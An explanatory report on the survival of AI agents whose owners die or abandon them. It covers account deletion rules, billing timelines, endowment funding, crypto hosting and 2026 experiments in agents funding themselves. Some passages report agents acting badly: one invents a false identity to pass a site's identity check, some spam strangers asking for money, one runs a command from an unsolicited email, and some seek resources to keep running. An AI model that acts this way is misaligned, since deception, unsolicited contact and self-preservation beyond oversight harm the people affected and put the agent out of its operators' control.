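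Google Cloud calls a project "orphaned" when it has no owner left, for instance because all its owners' Google accounts are gone. Google marks an orphaned project for deletion immediately and deletes it about 30 days later, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include projects with API activity in their logs and projects linked to a billing account. The collector's agent, on a Google server with a working card, would qualify for the billing exception even without logged API activity. Google also explains how a billing administrator can stop the charges on an orphaned project, which implies that such projects keep costing money.

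OpenAI and Anthropic may close a free consumer account that has been inactive for over a year, after giving notice. Separate business terms cover OpenAI's API.

Rules for personal accounts, as they stood in 2025, varied more:

- Google could delete a personal account after two years without use. Reading or sending an email counted as use, and Google's list made no distinction between a person and a program. An agent that checked a Gmail inbox every half hour would, on that wording, keep the account open indefinitely.
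- Microsoft required its personal account holders to sign in at least once every two years. An agent that signs in with a password would satisfy this. One that relies on a stored token might not, depending on how Microsoft counts a token's renewal.
- X asked users to log in at least every 30 days and reserved the right to remove accounts after prolonged inactivity. An agent that posts through X's programming interface may never log in, so under a literal reading a very busy account could be inactive.
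- Meta's rules for Facebook turned mainly on somebody reporting the death. Facebook then turned the profile into a memorial that nobody could log in to, or removed it if a close relative asked.

GitHub lets programmers run jobs on a schedule, but in a public repository it turns the schedule off after 60 days without activity in the repository. The job's own runs don't count as activity, so a script that fetches prices every night without changing the repository will stop two months after its author's last edit, even if it was working. In an organisation's repository, GitHub also disables a schedule when the person who last edited it leaves the organisation.

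The rule works because it depends on signs of maintenance rather than signs that the agent is running, but it is easy to escape. An agent that saves notes to its own repository creates activity each time, and programmers have published small add-ons that make pointless changes to keep a schedule running. Private repositories are exempt, and the rule wouldn't affect the radio collector's agent anyway, because its heartbeat runs on a rented server.

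### Who may ask for closure

Rules about deceased users depend on someone with the right standing reporting the death. Under their 2025 policies, Google dealt with immediate family and legal representatives, and X with a verified relative or a person acting for the estate. GitHub accepted requests from next of kin and also let users name a successor in advance. The successor could manage the dead user's public repositories 7 days after presenting a death certificate, or 21 days after presenting an obituary, but could not log in as that user. Microsoft told relatives who lacked the password that a personal account would close automatically after two years of inactivity, but an agent that kept signing in could prevent that.

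Hosts and model providers mostly deal with whoever controls the account, so an heir without the passwords has no obvious way to get it closed. Only the root user, who holds the account's master login, can close a standalone AWS account in the ordinary way. At Anthropic, a request to delete an organisation's API account has to come from its primary owner.

Google Cloud has a procedure for people who have lost access to a project that belongs to no organisation. Support staff write to every registered owner at all their known addresses and wait up to a week in total. If nobody answers, the applicant has to prove ownership with details such as the last amount billed or the names of keys and accounts inside the project. If an owner replies and refuses, Google won't grant access. An agent that handles its owner's email could send that refusal on a dead owner's behalf. An heir who can't get past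 these checks can still ask the bank to stop the card, and doesn't need to know anything about the agent to do so.

All of this depends on the family knowing what to close. The collector's relatives would probably think of his Facebook page, but they don't know about the server, the blog or the agent's own email address. The companies that provide those accounts have no reason to connect them with an obituary.

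None of the billing and inactivity rules described here provides for an agent whose operator has gone. Anthropic publishes separate limits for its Managed Agents service, but they restrict how many requests an organisation can make per minute. AWS holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it, but this rule doesn't require AWS to check that the customer is still there. Such a check would be technically simple. A provider could require a person to confirm once a year that an automated account should continue, much as GitHub's rule requires an occasional edit. This would also cut off some useful services whose owners had missed an email.

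### Two timelines

Suppose the radio collector dies on 9 March 2027. His server is at DigitalOcean, and his OpenAI account holds $10 of model credit that night. The agent uses 200,000 tokens a day, which costs 20 cents at an invented price of $1 per million. OpenAI tops the balance up to $10 whenever it falls to $5. DigitalOcean publishes no waiting period, so this example uses Liquid Web's 14 days.

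In the first case, the bank doesn't know he has died, and a direct debit pays the card bill. In the second, the card stops working the night he dies.

| Date | Card still works | Card fails at once |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March 2027 | The owner dies and the agent runs at the next half hour | The same |
| 1 April | DigitalOcean collects the bill for March | The charge fails; DigitalOcean emails the owner and leaves the server on |
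| 3 April | The balance reaches $5 and OpenAI charges the card | The top-up fails and the agent starts on its last $5 |
| 15 April | The agent is still running | DigitalOcean powers the server down and the agent stops |
| 28 April | OpenAI charges the card again | The credit would have run out today |
| 30 September 2028 | The card expires; the bank issues a new one and merchants in the updating scheme get the new date | |
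| 9 March 2029 | Google may delete a personal account that neither he nor the agent has used for two years | |

If the card stops working, the agent lasts 37 days and leaves $2.60 of credit unspent. If DigitalOcean waited 30 days instead of 14 to shut off the server, the server would stay on until 1 May and the credit would run out first, on 28 April. The agent's survival also depends on the day of the month the owner dies, because DigitalOcean bills in arrears. The first charge that can fail comes almost a month after a death on the 2nd, but only a day after a death on the 31st.

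While the card works, none of the events dated in the table stops the agent. Suppose the collector's sister finds a bank statement and the bank closes the card on 10 June 2027. OpenAI last topped up the balance on 23 May, so $6.40 remains, enough for 32 days. DigitalOcean's next charge fails on 1 July, and it would power down the server on 15 July, but the agent runs out of OpenAI credit first, on 12 July, 125 days after its owner's death. The first 93 of those days passed before the bank learned of the death and closed the card, and the companies' own rules account for the last 32.

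A more expensive agent would stop sooner after the card closed. If OpenClaw's heartbeat sends the whole conversation history, it uses 4.8 million tokens a day. At the same price, that costs $4.80 a day, so even a full $10 balance would last only about two days. The expensive agent would also be easier to find, because it would put a $5 charge on the card almost every day. The cheap agent's $5 charge appears every 25 days, and a grieving relative could easily take it for a streaming service.

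## How long prepaid credit, endowments and crypto wallets could pay for an agent

Once the bank closes the radio collector's card, his agent has about a month of money left. If he had left it a fixed sum instead, the number of days it could run would be that sum divided by its daily cost. For example, $600 would last 20 days at $30 a day, or 40 days at $15. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that started with $600 and later ran on an allowance of $15 a day.

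The collector's agent is much cheaper. It uses 20 cents' worth of model calls a day, and a $6-a-month server adds about 20 cents more, so $600 would keep it running for 1,500 days, or a little over four years. This assumes that prices stay the same and the balance earns nothing. Those assumptions make little difference over a few weeks, but over decades they can matter more than the size of the balance.

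### A fund that never runs out

An endowment is a fund large enough to pay a recurring cost indefinitely. Suppose an agent's first yearly bill is *C*, due at the end of the year, and each later bill is smaller than the last by a fraction *g*. The fund earns a return *r* each year after inflation. To cover the first bill, the owner has to set aside *C*/(1 + *r*) today, which will grow to *C* by the time the bill is due. The second bill is smaller and the money for it has two years to grow, so it needs *C*(1 − *g*)/(1 + *r*)². Adding up all the bills gives

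Fund = *C*/(1 + *r*) + *C*(1 − *g*)/(1 + *r*)² + *C*(1 − *g*)²/(1 + *r*)³ + …

Each term is the previous one multiplied by (1 − *g*)/(1 + *r*). As long as that ratio is below 1, the endless series has a finite total:

Fund = *C*/(*r* + *g*)

An agent that costs $30 a day costs $10,950 a year. If its costs stay flat, the interest on a $365,000 endowment earning 3% a year would pay for it indefinitely. If its costs fall by 20% a year, an endowment of about $47,600 would be enough.

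The result depends mostly on *g*, because a safe return after inflation is rarely more than a few percent, while the price of computing can change by far more than that in a year. The table shows the fund that the $30-a-day agent would need at different values of *g*, and what would happen if its owner assumed 20% and was wrong.

| Yearly change in the agent's costs | Fund needed | How long $47,600 would last |
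|---|---|---|
| Rise of 2% | $1,095,000 | 4.6 years |
| None | $365,000 | 4.7 years |
| Fall of 5% | $136,900 | 5.3 years |
| Fall of 10% | $84,200 | 6.2 years |
| Fall of 15% | $60,800 | 7.9 years |
| Fall of 20% | $47,600 | Indefinitely |

If costs rise by 3% a year or more, no sum is large enough.

### Model calls and server rent

The price of model calls fell much faster than 20% a year in 2026. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the average price per token on its marketplace, which sells access to models from dozens of companies, fell by 84% between early January and late November. Accounts whose usage looked automated paid $1.00 per million tokens in January and $0.12 in November. At the November price, the collector's agent would spend 2.4 cents a day on model calls instead of 20, and $10 of credit would last 417 days, which is longer than credit from OpenAI or Anthropic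 stays valid.

But an abandoned agent might get little of this saving, because part of the fall came from customers moving to cheaper models, especially open-weight ones, which anyone can download and host. Open-weight models grew from 31% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025 to 73% in one week of November 2026. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026) tracked the listed prices of 421 paid models on the marketplace for 90 days, and 76% of them never changed. Among closed models, which only their makers serve, 6% changed price. In November, price rises were almost as common as cuts, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026). Yet EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price, weighted by use, was 39% lower that month than in October, a drop that customers switching models would explain.

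Makers of closed models sometimes cut the price of an existing model. Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, lists an 80% cut to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in July. Other savings came with new releases. Woolf estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs 40–60% less to use than Opus 5, but an agent set to use Opus 5 doesn't get that saving.

Agents that send requests in quick succession also pay less per token, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed and kept in a cache. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly eight times as much as a cached one, and the typical automated account sends a request every 8.5 seconds. The collector's agent wakes every half hour, by which time the provider may have cleared the cache, so the average price of $0.12 per million tokens is probably too low for it.

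Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, describes how the rental price of GPUs, the chips that run AI models, rose in 2026 while token prices fell. An agent that rented a GPU to run its own model would have faced a rising bill. The collector's small server has no GPU, so GPU prices are a poor guide to his rent. Phillips attributes the fall in token prices partly to a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that the industry's costs exceed what it charges. If that is right, token prices could rise again, and an owner who assumed they would keep falling for decades as they did in 2026 would leave far too little money.

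Costs that change at different rates need separate funds. Suppose $20 of the $30 a day pays for model calls that get 50% cheaper every year, and $10 pays for a server whose rent stays flat. The fund for model calls needs $7,300/(0.03 + 0.50), or about $13,800. The fund for the server needs $3,650/0.03, or about $121,700. The server is a third of the first year's bill but 90% of the two funds combined.

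### Reserved servers and permanent storage

The large cloud companies usually let customers reserve a server for one or three years, and AWS lets them pay for the whole term upfront. The payment covers the hourly charge for a certain type of machine, but disk space and network traffic are still billed monthly. If the customer's card fails in the second month, AWS can suspend the account over a small storage charge, even though the machine is paid for three years. If the card keeps working, the end of the term doesn't stop the agent, because AWS leaves the machine on and starts charging the ordinary hourly rate.

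Arweave, a blockchain network, offers much longer terms, but only for storage. A user makes one payment that covers 20 copies of a file for 200 years at current prices, according to *Arweave* (Williams, Kedia and colleagues, 2023). The network bases the price on what it paid its miners, who store the files on their computers, over the previous six weeks. The payment goes into a shared endowment held in Arweave's own token, AR. Miners who prove they still have the data earn newly issued tokens and transaction fees, and the endowment makes up any shortfall.

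The endowment formula gives 200 years' worth of payments (*C*/0.005 = 200*C*) when *r* is zero and *g* is 0.5%. A fund of that size lasts indefinitely if the token's price holds steady and storage costs fall by at least 0.5% a year. Williams and colleagues put the average annual fall over the past 50 years at about 38.5%. At that rate, 2.6 years' worth of payments would be enough, and they intend the large margin to absorb falls in the price of AR.

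Permaweb Journal, which promotes Arweave, reports that the endowment paid out no tokens in roughly the network's first seven years. During that time, miners were also earning newly issued tokens. Arweave will never issue more than 66 million, and figures in Blockworks' *Token Transparency Arweave* (2026) imply that fewer than 350,000 were left to issue in June 2026. As new tokens run out, the endowment will have to pay out more unless fees grow, so its record so far is weak evidence about the next two centuries.

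Arweave could preserve the code and notes of the collector's agent long after his server had gone, but it wouldn't run the agent. Somebody would have to download the files and restart it elsewhere.

### Balances that a program spends itself

The Internet Computer is a blockchain network that runs programs and stores data. Each program, called a canister, holds a balance of prepaid units called cycles, which the network deducts as the canister computes and stores data. A canister can set its own timers, so it can run repeatedly without an outside trigger.

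One trillion cycles cost about $1.37 in May 2026, according to Internet Computer's *Cycle costs*. The network ties this price to a basket of national currencies, so a crash in its token, ICP, doesn't shrink a balance already converted to cycles. Cycles can't be converted back into ICP, according to *Cycles*. Internet Computer's *Cycles management* estimates that a simple canister with moderate traffic uses 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cycles a month. At that rate, five trillion cycles, which cost less than $7, would last between ten months and just over four years.

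By default, a canister freezes when its balance can no longer cover 30 days of idle charges. It then rejects any request that would change its data, but the network keeps charging it for storage. According to Internet Computer, when the balance reaches zero, the network permanently deletes the canister's code and data and keeps only its identifier, list of controllers and settings. For example, a canister that stores one gibibyte pays about 0.33 trillion cycles a month for storage. If it spends another 0.17 trillion a month on activity and starts with 5 trillion, it will freeze after a little over nine months and be deleted, apart from those records, about a month later.

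The network doesn't alert anyone when a canister's balance is low. But anyone can top up any canister, and doing so revives a frozen one. A stranger or an automatic payment service could therefore keep an abandoned agent running without having any control over it.

A canister can contact an outside language model over the internet, but cycles don't cover the model provider's charges. In the network's standard mode, all the machines that run the canister, usually 13, make the same call, so the provider could charge for 13 answers to one question. A cheaper mode sends the call from a single machine.

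Akash is a marketplace where computer owners bid to host other people's programs. As Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* explains, the customer posts a description of what the program needs, accepts a bid and puts a deposit in an escrow account. The account pays the host about every six seconds at the agreed price. When it is empty, the program stops immediately, with no grace period like DigitalOcean's past-due stage.

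The host can also end the agreement early, though this is rare. If it does, the unspent deposit goes back to the customer's wallet, and someone has to accept a new bid and send the program to the new host. The collector's agent can't do that, so it would stop even though its wallet still held money.

Akash's managed website removes some of this work. According to Akash Network, it keeps about two days' costs in each program's escrow account and refills the account from the customer's balance. A customer can also set a maximum running time or have the site charge a card when the balance runs low, though charging a card makes the agent depend on one again. Agoric's *Akash Lease Management* describes a program on another blockchain that monitors an Akash deployment's funds and adds more when they fall below a threshold. With enough money, such a program could pay an agent's host for years.

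The agent would still have to buy model calls. Qu and colleagues name OpenRouter and AI/ML API as services that sell them for cryptocurrency. They also mention x402, a payment standard under which a server replies to a request with a price and the agent pays from its wallet before it gets an answer. Paying per call keeps the rest of the money in the agent's wallet, so the agent doesn't lose it if the seller goes out of business.

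| Arrangement | What the owner pays for in advance | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved cloud server | Computing for one or three years | An unpaid bill for disk or traffic; after the term, a failed card |
| Arweave | Storage, with no fixed end | An endowment too small to pay miners |
| Internet Computer | Computing and storage | A balance too low for 30 days of idling |
| Akash | Computing | Empty escrow, or a host that withdraws |
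| Model credit bought with cryptocurrency | Model calls | Spent or expired credit, or a seller that closes |
| x402 | Nothing | An empty or frozen wallet, or no seller |

No single arrangement in the table pays for everything an agent needs. An agent on Akash with a full escrow account still stops working if it has no money for model calls.

### What can happen to the money

A fund held in a volatile token can run out early even if the token later recovers. Suppose an agent starts with $600 in such a token and spends $15 a day. If the token loses half its value after ten days, the remaining $450 becomes $225. The agent then stops on day 25 instead of day 40, and a recovery on day 30 would be too late to prevent that.

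Stablecoins avoid most of that risk, but Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest, can freeze the coins at a particular address. If an issuer froze the funds of the collector's agent by mistake, there would be no living owner to appeal, and the agent's payments would stop going through.

Stablecoins also usually pay no interest to someone who just holds them, so an unattended wallet doesn't earn the 3% return in the endowment formula. Without that return, $365,000 would pay for the $30-a-day agent for about 33 years instead of indefinitely, or about 25 years if the agent's costs rose with inflation of 2% a year. The lost interest matters much less when costs are falling quickly. If they fell 20% a year, a fund that earned nothing would need $54,750 instead of $47,600. A program could lend out the money automatically to earn a return, but somebody would have to notice if the borrower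 or the lending service got into trouble.

The marketplace could also fail before the money runs out. A marketplace with a 10% chance of closing each year would have a 35% chance of being open after ten years. An agent that couldn't move to another seller would stop when the marketplace closed. Arweave's endowment can't move elsewhere either. Its payments follow fixed rules, and according to Blockworks, Arweave has no foundation or formal governing body to manage the endowment.

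### Leaving the money to a trustee

A legal trust can deal with many of these problems because it puts a person in charge of the money. The trustee can invest the fund, find a new host when the old one closes, and appeal against a frozen account. Ordinary trusts need a beneficiary, and an agent can't be one because the law treats it as property. But the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, allows trusts of up to 21 years for a purpose such as keeping a particular program running.

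A trustee who reads what the agent writes and can switch it off is a kind of operator, so the agent isn't abandoned. If the trustee only pays the invoices, they aren't operating the agent, but a seller with a complaint about it could still contact them if the seller knew the trust existed.

Trustees also charge fees. An annual fee of 1% of the fund would cut a 3% return to 2%, which would raise the amount the $30-a-day agent needs from $365,000 to $547,500 if its costs stayed flat. The collector's agent costs about $146 a year, so it would need less than $5,000 with a 3% return and flat costs, but few professional trustees would take on a fund that small.

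## Field experiments with agents that must live on a budget

An agent with a fixed sum eventually runs out of money unless it can earn enough to replace what it spends. To test whether agents could do this, several groups in 2026 gave them a small amount of money and let them look for income. These agents all had operators who could read the logs, fix faults and add money, so the experiments provide little evidence about how long an agent lasts when nobody is there to repair it.

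### Six agents with $600 each

OpenLife is the best documented of these experiments. Masumori and colleagues modified OpenClaw and used it to run six agents, starting with one called sami in late March 2026. The agents' only assigned task was to stay in operation. Every model call reduced an agent's balance, and the researchers defined an empty balance as death. The agents sami and uro used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agent called me used GPT-5.4, and nyx used Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that ran on a local machine.

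Each of the six ran out of its $600 before it earned enough to keep going. From 9 May the researchers kept them running on an allowance of $15 a day. The paper doesn't give the date each balance reached zero, so it can't show which model made the money last longest.

Sami wasted some money early on by waking every five minutes, or 288 times a day, at a few cents each time. At five cents, that is $14.40 of the $20 a day that $600 allows over a month. Sami openlife's *Week 1* (2026), an article published under the agent's name, puts the share at 85% of the budget. The researchers lengthened the interval. If sami's operators had been gone, it would probably have run out of money much sooner.

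The agents tried to earn money. They posted in bulk but got little response, and at one point their posts were dismissed as "slop". Platforms blocked their attempts to sell things, and logins failed. Masumori and colleagues blame both the agents, which weren't yet good at sustained work of their own choosing, and an internet that gives them almost no way to earn. Phone verification and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) are designed for human customers. Meanwhile, uro composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and the agents together devised a way to prove to one another that they were running autonomously, but neither effort brought in any money.

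An agent first earned income on its own initiative in mid-June, about twelve weeks into the experiment. Sami collected 20 of its essays into a short book, which a stranger bought for $5, a third of one day's allowance.

### What the researchers changed along the way

Masumori and colleagues describe OpenLife as a proof of concept. It would make a poor controlled experiment. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers added new memory tools, sensors and background processes during the run. The agents could also find out that they were part of a study of artificial life, and several discussed it.

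The largest change was to the prompt. OpenClaw's default instructions called the agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers removed that clause, ended the agent's habit of staying silent when idle, and described it as artificial life. Self-initiated messages then rose steeply, though other changes happened around the same time. An ordinary OpenClaw agent whose owner has died would still have the default instructions, so it would probably be quieter than sami and less likely to look for money.

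These confounds make it hard to say why the agents behaved as they did, but the financial result still stands. The six agents didn't earn enough to cover their costs, even with people opening accounts for them and fixing their faults. An abandoned agent of the same ability would have had less help. On the other hand, nobody built OpenLife's agents to be good at one profitable job. The researchers say that a model that competently solves a problem it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. A dead trader's bot or an unattended online shop would already have a line of business.

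An unwatched agent could also go wrong by acting on a stranger's message. Liv received an access key in an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. No serious harm followed, and the agents later began recording how far they trusted each contact. But an abandoned agent that looks for work has to read messages from strangers, and some will contain instructions.

### Sami's own accounts

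Sami also writes a blog, and its figures for the same period don't match the paper's. samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You* put the agent's costs at $870 after 58 days. Two later posts, *The Paper Got Rejected* and *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, put the total at about $2,370 on days 75 and 79 respectively.

| Account | Daily budget | Total spent | Total earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog, day 58 | $15 | $870 | $50 |
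| Blog, day 75 (6 June) | Not stated | About $2,370 | $50 |
| Blog, day 79 | $30 | About $2,370 | $50 |
| Paper's terms, applied up to 14 June | $600 in total, then $15 a day from 9 May | About $1,155 | $5 |

The blog's totals look like a daily rate multiplied by a number of days, since $15 times 58 is exactly $870 and $30 times 79 is exactly $2,370. If both totals were right, sami would have spent $1,500 in the 17 days between the first post and the second, or $88 a day, far above any budget mentioned in the blog or the paper. The last row of the table is also multiplication, but it uses the researchers' published terms, so it is the better estimate. The day numbers are unreliable too. sami openlife's *$600 to Live* (2026) gives 27 March as sami's start date, which would make 6 June its 72nd day, not its 75th.

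The two accounts of sami's income are easier to reconcile. The $50 in the blog came from one contract in the second week, to build a bot for an early client. The $5 in the paper is the first income sami earned outside the tasks the researchers had assigned. They probably didn't count the bot contract because someone had arranged it, though the paper doesn't mention the contract. On any of these figures, sami earned less than 6% of what it cost to run.

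The blog is more useful on how an agent loses its accounts. Dev.to and Zenn, two publishing sites for programmers, banned or suspended sami without giving a reason, and GitHub suspended it too. The marketplace NEAR Agent Market rejected all its bids, and it got no jobs from another marketplace, ClawGig. According to samiopenlife, all its ways of earning money failed within about 40 days. These are the agent's own claims, but they fit the paper's description of blocked channels. Of the six needs, sami was losing its credentials while it still had money.

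Sales did pick up over the summer. At day 99, sami had written 170 essays and sold one book, according to samiopenlife's *170 Essays. 1 Sale*. samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (2026) reports six sales by 2 August, three of them to the same reader. The total reached 11 sales and $55 on 12 August, according to samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. Sami's records are inconsistent here too. samiopenlife's *What It's Like When the Numbers Jump* attributes a rise from six sales to ten to two purchases of three books each, which would bring the total to twelve.

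If the $15 daily allowance continued, those two months cost about $900, and the $55 from the books covered 6% of it. That income still averages 92 cents a day, more than twice what the radio collector's agent costs to run. A cheap agent with a small, steady income could in principle break even, in the sense Qu and colleagues define, long before an expensive one. But sami spent about $15 a day producing the books, and it had help selling them. Masumori set up the files, the shop and the payment processing for the fourth volume because sami couldn't do it itself.

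### The story that five agents died

A different account of OpenLife circulated later in the year. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own; five ran out of money and shut down, while the sixth, sami, survived by supporting itself. Enterprise DNA, a data-training company, warned readers that all this came from a single thread on X.

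The paper contradicts nearly every part of the story. The researchers didn't walk away, and none of the agents, including sami, supported itself. The paper's records cover all six agents and run to 11 June, more than a month after the allowance began. The story's source may have taken "no agent earned enough" to mean that the others had stopped.

Sami was still publishing on 13 August and expected its sales to feature in a talk a week later. The public evidence after June is mostly about sami, so some of the other five agents may have stopped since then. If any did, the researchers may have ended their allowance, which would show nothing about the agents' ability to earn.

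Sami's "job" needs similar caution. In its first week, sami announced that it had become a founding member of a company called Their Inc. (sami openlife, *Day 6*). Masumori lists the same company as one of his affiliations on the OpenLife paper, so sami was hardly hired by an outside employer in open competition.

### Automaton and the missing count of survivors

Conway Research's *Automaton*, released in February 2026, applies the same rule in software that anyone can install. The program creates its own crypto wallet, behaves differently depending on its balance, and uses stablecoins to buy a server and model calls from Conway Cloud, a service that doesn't require a human account.

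| Tier | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Normal | Uses the strongest models and wakes often |
| Low compute | Switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops non-essential tasks |
| Critical | Uses the model as little as possible and looks for any income |
| Dead | Stops, because the balance is zero |

The lower tiers make an agent last longer than its balance divided by its normal daily cost. Suppose an agent has $50, normally spends $5 a day, and cuts that to 50 cents when it enters the low-compute tier. Without the tiers, it lasts 10 days. If it switches when $10 is left, it lasts 28 days, 8 at full cost and 20 at the reduced cost. If it switches only at the last dollar, it gains less than two days. An abandoned agent that switched early would be in the low-compute tier for most of its remaining time, waking rarely and giving outsiders less to notice.

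Conway Research advertises that an automaton needs no human operator, but its toolkit includes a command that lets the creator add money. An automaton that is still running after six months may therefore be earning its own money, or its creator may be funding it. An automaton can also start "child" agents with their own wallets, but any that run on Conway Cloud would stop if that service closed.

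Three days after the launch, Christopher (2026) wrote in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* that it was "yet to be verified" whether Conway Cloud could deliver at any meaningful scale. He also reported Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's objection that such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI. When an operator abandons an agent, that feedback stops altogether.

The cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reported more than 18,000 registered automatons within days of the launch. There is no matching count of how many kept running, and registering one takes little of its owner's attention. Records of other agents show how large the gap between registered and running agents could be. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 386,665 agent identities on public blockchains in August, under the same identity standard that Automaton uses. They then drew a sample from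 the agents that advertised a service for other software to call. The sample was linked to 605 wallets, and 160 of these had sent no successful transaction since the start of the year. The other 445 counted as active even if they had sent only one, so an agent that made a payment in January and then stopped would still count.

The evidence on individual automatons is only anecdotal. Tiphis published *Surviving as an AI Agent* in the voice of an agent called Fortune Cat, which had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had $7.61 left. The agent had started 371 short-lived worker agents, all of which had stopped. The article lists "revenue models that actually work" and ends by asking for tips, but it doesn't report any revenue.

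Spore.fun, the earlier experiment in which agents issued tokens to pay their costs, also let the agents produce offspring. Token sales can pay for a server while people still want to buy, but they aren't payment for useful work. The agents could communicate with their developers over social media, so they weren't on their own.

### A graveyard with two causes of death

Build or Die is a commercial service that rents out small computers, each with an agent and a wallet. It publishes an obituary for every agent that stops. Its list of these obituaries, *The Graveyard*, has 66 entries, and the dates in the first 20 run from February to May 2026. One agent, base-bridge, woke 950 times while offering a service and never had a customer. Another spent $2.61 building a website that would pay people five dollars to watch advertisements.

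Six of the same 20 entries list an exhausted budget as the cause, five list a user killing the agent, and nine list no cause. The agents that exhausted their budgets ran for 152 to 950 wake-ups, and those that users killed ran for 7 to 239. The sample is small, and users may have chosen to kill the agents that were doing badly. Still, nearly half of the recorded causes were user interventions, which don't happen to abandoned agents. If users had abandoned those five agents instead, the agents could have run until their budgets ran out.

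The site's eight highest-spending public agents had used $51.73 over 3,268 wake-ups, or about 1.6 cents each time, according to build or die's *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026). At that rate, the $5 of free credit that the service gave new customers would last only about six and a half days for an agent that woke every half hour. One agent on a Claude Sonnet model spent much faster, at $11 a day, and didn't last a week, according to Product Hunt's *build or die*.

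A graveyard can't give a survival rate because it leaves out agents that are still running. The Product Hunt page reported 13 dead out of just over 20 launched as of an earlier date, but it doesn't separate agents that earned money from those whose owners kept paying. Another anecdote from that winter, *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026), describes an agent that began in February with a server and about $10 in cryptocurrency. After 12 days it had earned nothing, the same outcome as in most of the obituaries.

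### What agents were earning by late summer

Most of these failures date from the first half of 2026, and stronger models have come out since. In a more recent study, the broadest measurement of agents' income, Jin and colleagues examined payments made through x402, the pay-per-call standard, on the Base blockchain over the 30 days to early August. They found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers.

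The average payment was about 5.5 cents, and the average seller took in $7.58 for the month, or 25 cents a day. That wouldn't cover the collector's agent at 40 cents a day, let alone sami at $15. But if model prices fell to OpenRouter's November average, the collector's agent would cost about 22 cents a day, mostly for server rent, which an average seller's income would just cover. The sellers' combined income would have supported about 1,400 agents on sami's allowance.

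An average over 84,314 sellers can hide a few large earners and many addresses that received almost nothing. Not every seller is an AI agent, since an ordinary company can also charge for its data through x402, and one company can hold many addresses. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) adds that some of the payments may go from an operator to itself. Its test is whether the money reaches someone outside the payer's control. Only such payments help an abandoned agent, because moving money between its own wallets doesn't pay the host.

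Better models should help with part of the problem. The Remote Labor Index, the benchmark of freelance projects on which agents did badly in 2025, gives each agent a finished description of the work. A much higher score would show that agents had become good at doing jobs. But OpenLife's agents struggled to find customers, keep accounts open and get paid, which the benchmark does not test. A stronger model may write better pitches, but a website that bans automated accounts will still ban an agent that discloses that it is automated.

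Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two runs in which a second language model simulated the internet, so that no real person could be harmed. Each agent's prompt was to make money or die. Neither earned anything. The agent that believed it had only 10,000 tokens left kept reminding itself to stay within the law, while the one with a million tokens invented a name, birth date and address for a site that had asked for its real identity. Both had concluded that the world was simulated, so their conduct is weak evidence of what they would do on the real internet.

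By September, agents looking for income were bothering people who had never signed up for an experiment. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, reported that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen emails in six weeks from agents on a platform called iLands. Many asked for paid writing work. One, named Yun, had been trying for two weeks to earn its first $20 from outside the platform and had gone 26 days without an order. Jeff Sebo, a professor at New York University, received at least 30 emails from AI agents within several days.

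Tangermann also reported that the platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo, said that no human had directed the messages, and added an unsubscribe option. An agent that begs by email is easier to notice than one that spends its savings without contacting anyone. But Sebo's complaint worked because someone at iLands was there to answer it. If the agent's operator had died, the emails would have kept coming until a hosting or email company intervened.

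## Audits of idle servers and forgotten cloud resources

Companies were paying for computers that nobody used long before they ran AI agents. Auditors call a server comatose if it is switched on but has done no useful work for six months or more. Counts of these servers show how easily an organisation can keep paying for something it has forgotten.

### Counting comatose servers

The best-known count comes from *New data supports finding that 30 percent of servers are ‘Comatose’* (2015), by Koomey, a research fellow at Stanford University, and Taylor, a partner at the consultancy Anthesis. They examined six months of data from 2014 on nearly 4,000 servers in five data centres and found that 30% were comatose. They left out machines waiting to go into service but included some that companies had bought and would never need, so some of the 30% had never had a user.

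Earlier estimates had less data behind them. In 2008, the consulting firm McKinsey put the share of idle servers at "up to 30%". *Decommissioning as a Discipline* (Heslin, 2014) reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centres, estimated about 20% from industry experience. Eight months later, the institute's estimate was up to 30%, according to its *Visa and AOL Take Top Honors* (2015). In 2009, the Green Grid, an industry group, surveyed 188 people, mostly American data-centre managers. Almost 80% had unused servers, according to *The green grid saga* (2012), but that figure doesn't show how many each had.

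In *Zombie/Comatose Servers Redux*, Koomey and Taylor (2017) repeated the count with more than 16,000 physical servers. They also examined about 32,000 virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical one.

| Machines | Year of data | Comatose |
|---|---|---|
| Physical servers in the five original facilities | 2014 | 30% |
| Physical servers in seven new facilities | 2015 | 23% |
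| Both groups together | 2014 and 2015 | 25% |
| Virtual machines | 2015 | About 30% |
| Physical servers in four of the original facilities | 2014 | 34% |
| Physical servers in the same four facilities | 2015 | 8% |

The share of comatose servers fell from 34% to 8% after the managers received a report on how many idle machines they had. One of the five original facilities withheld its data in the second year. The published shares imply that roughly 18% of its 1,000 or so servers were comatose, about half the share in the other four.

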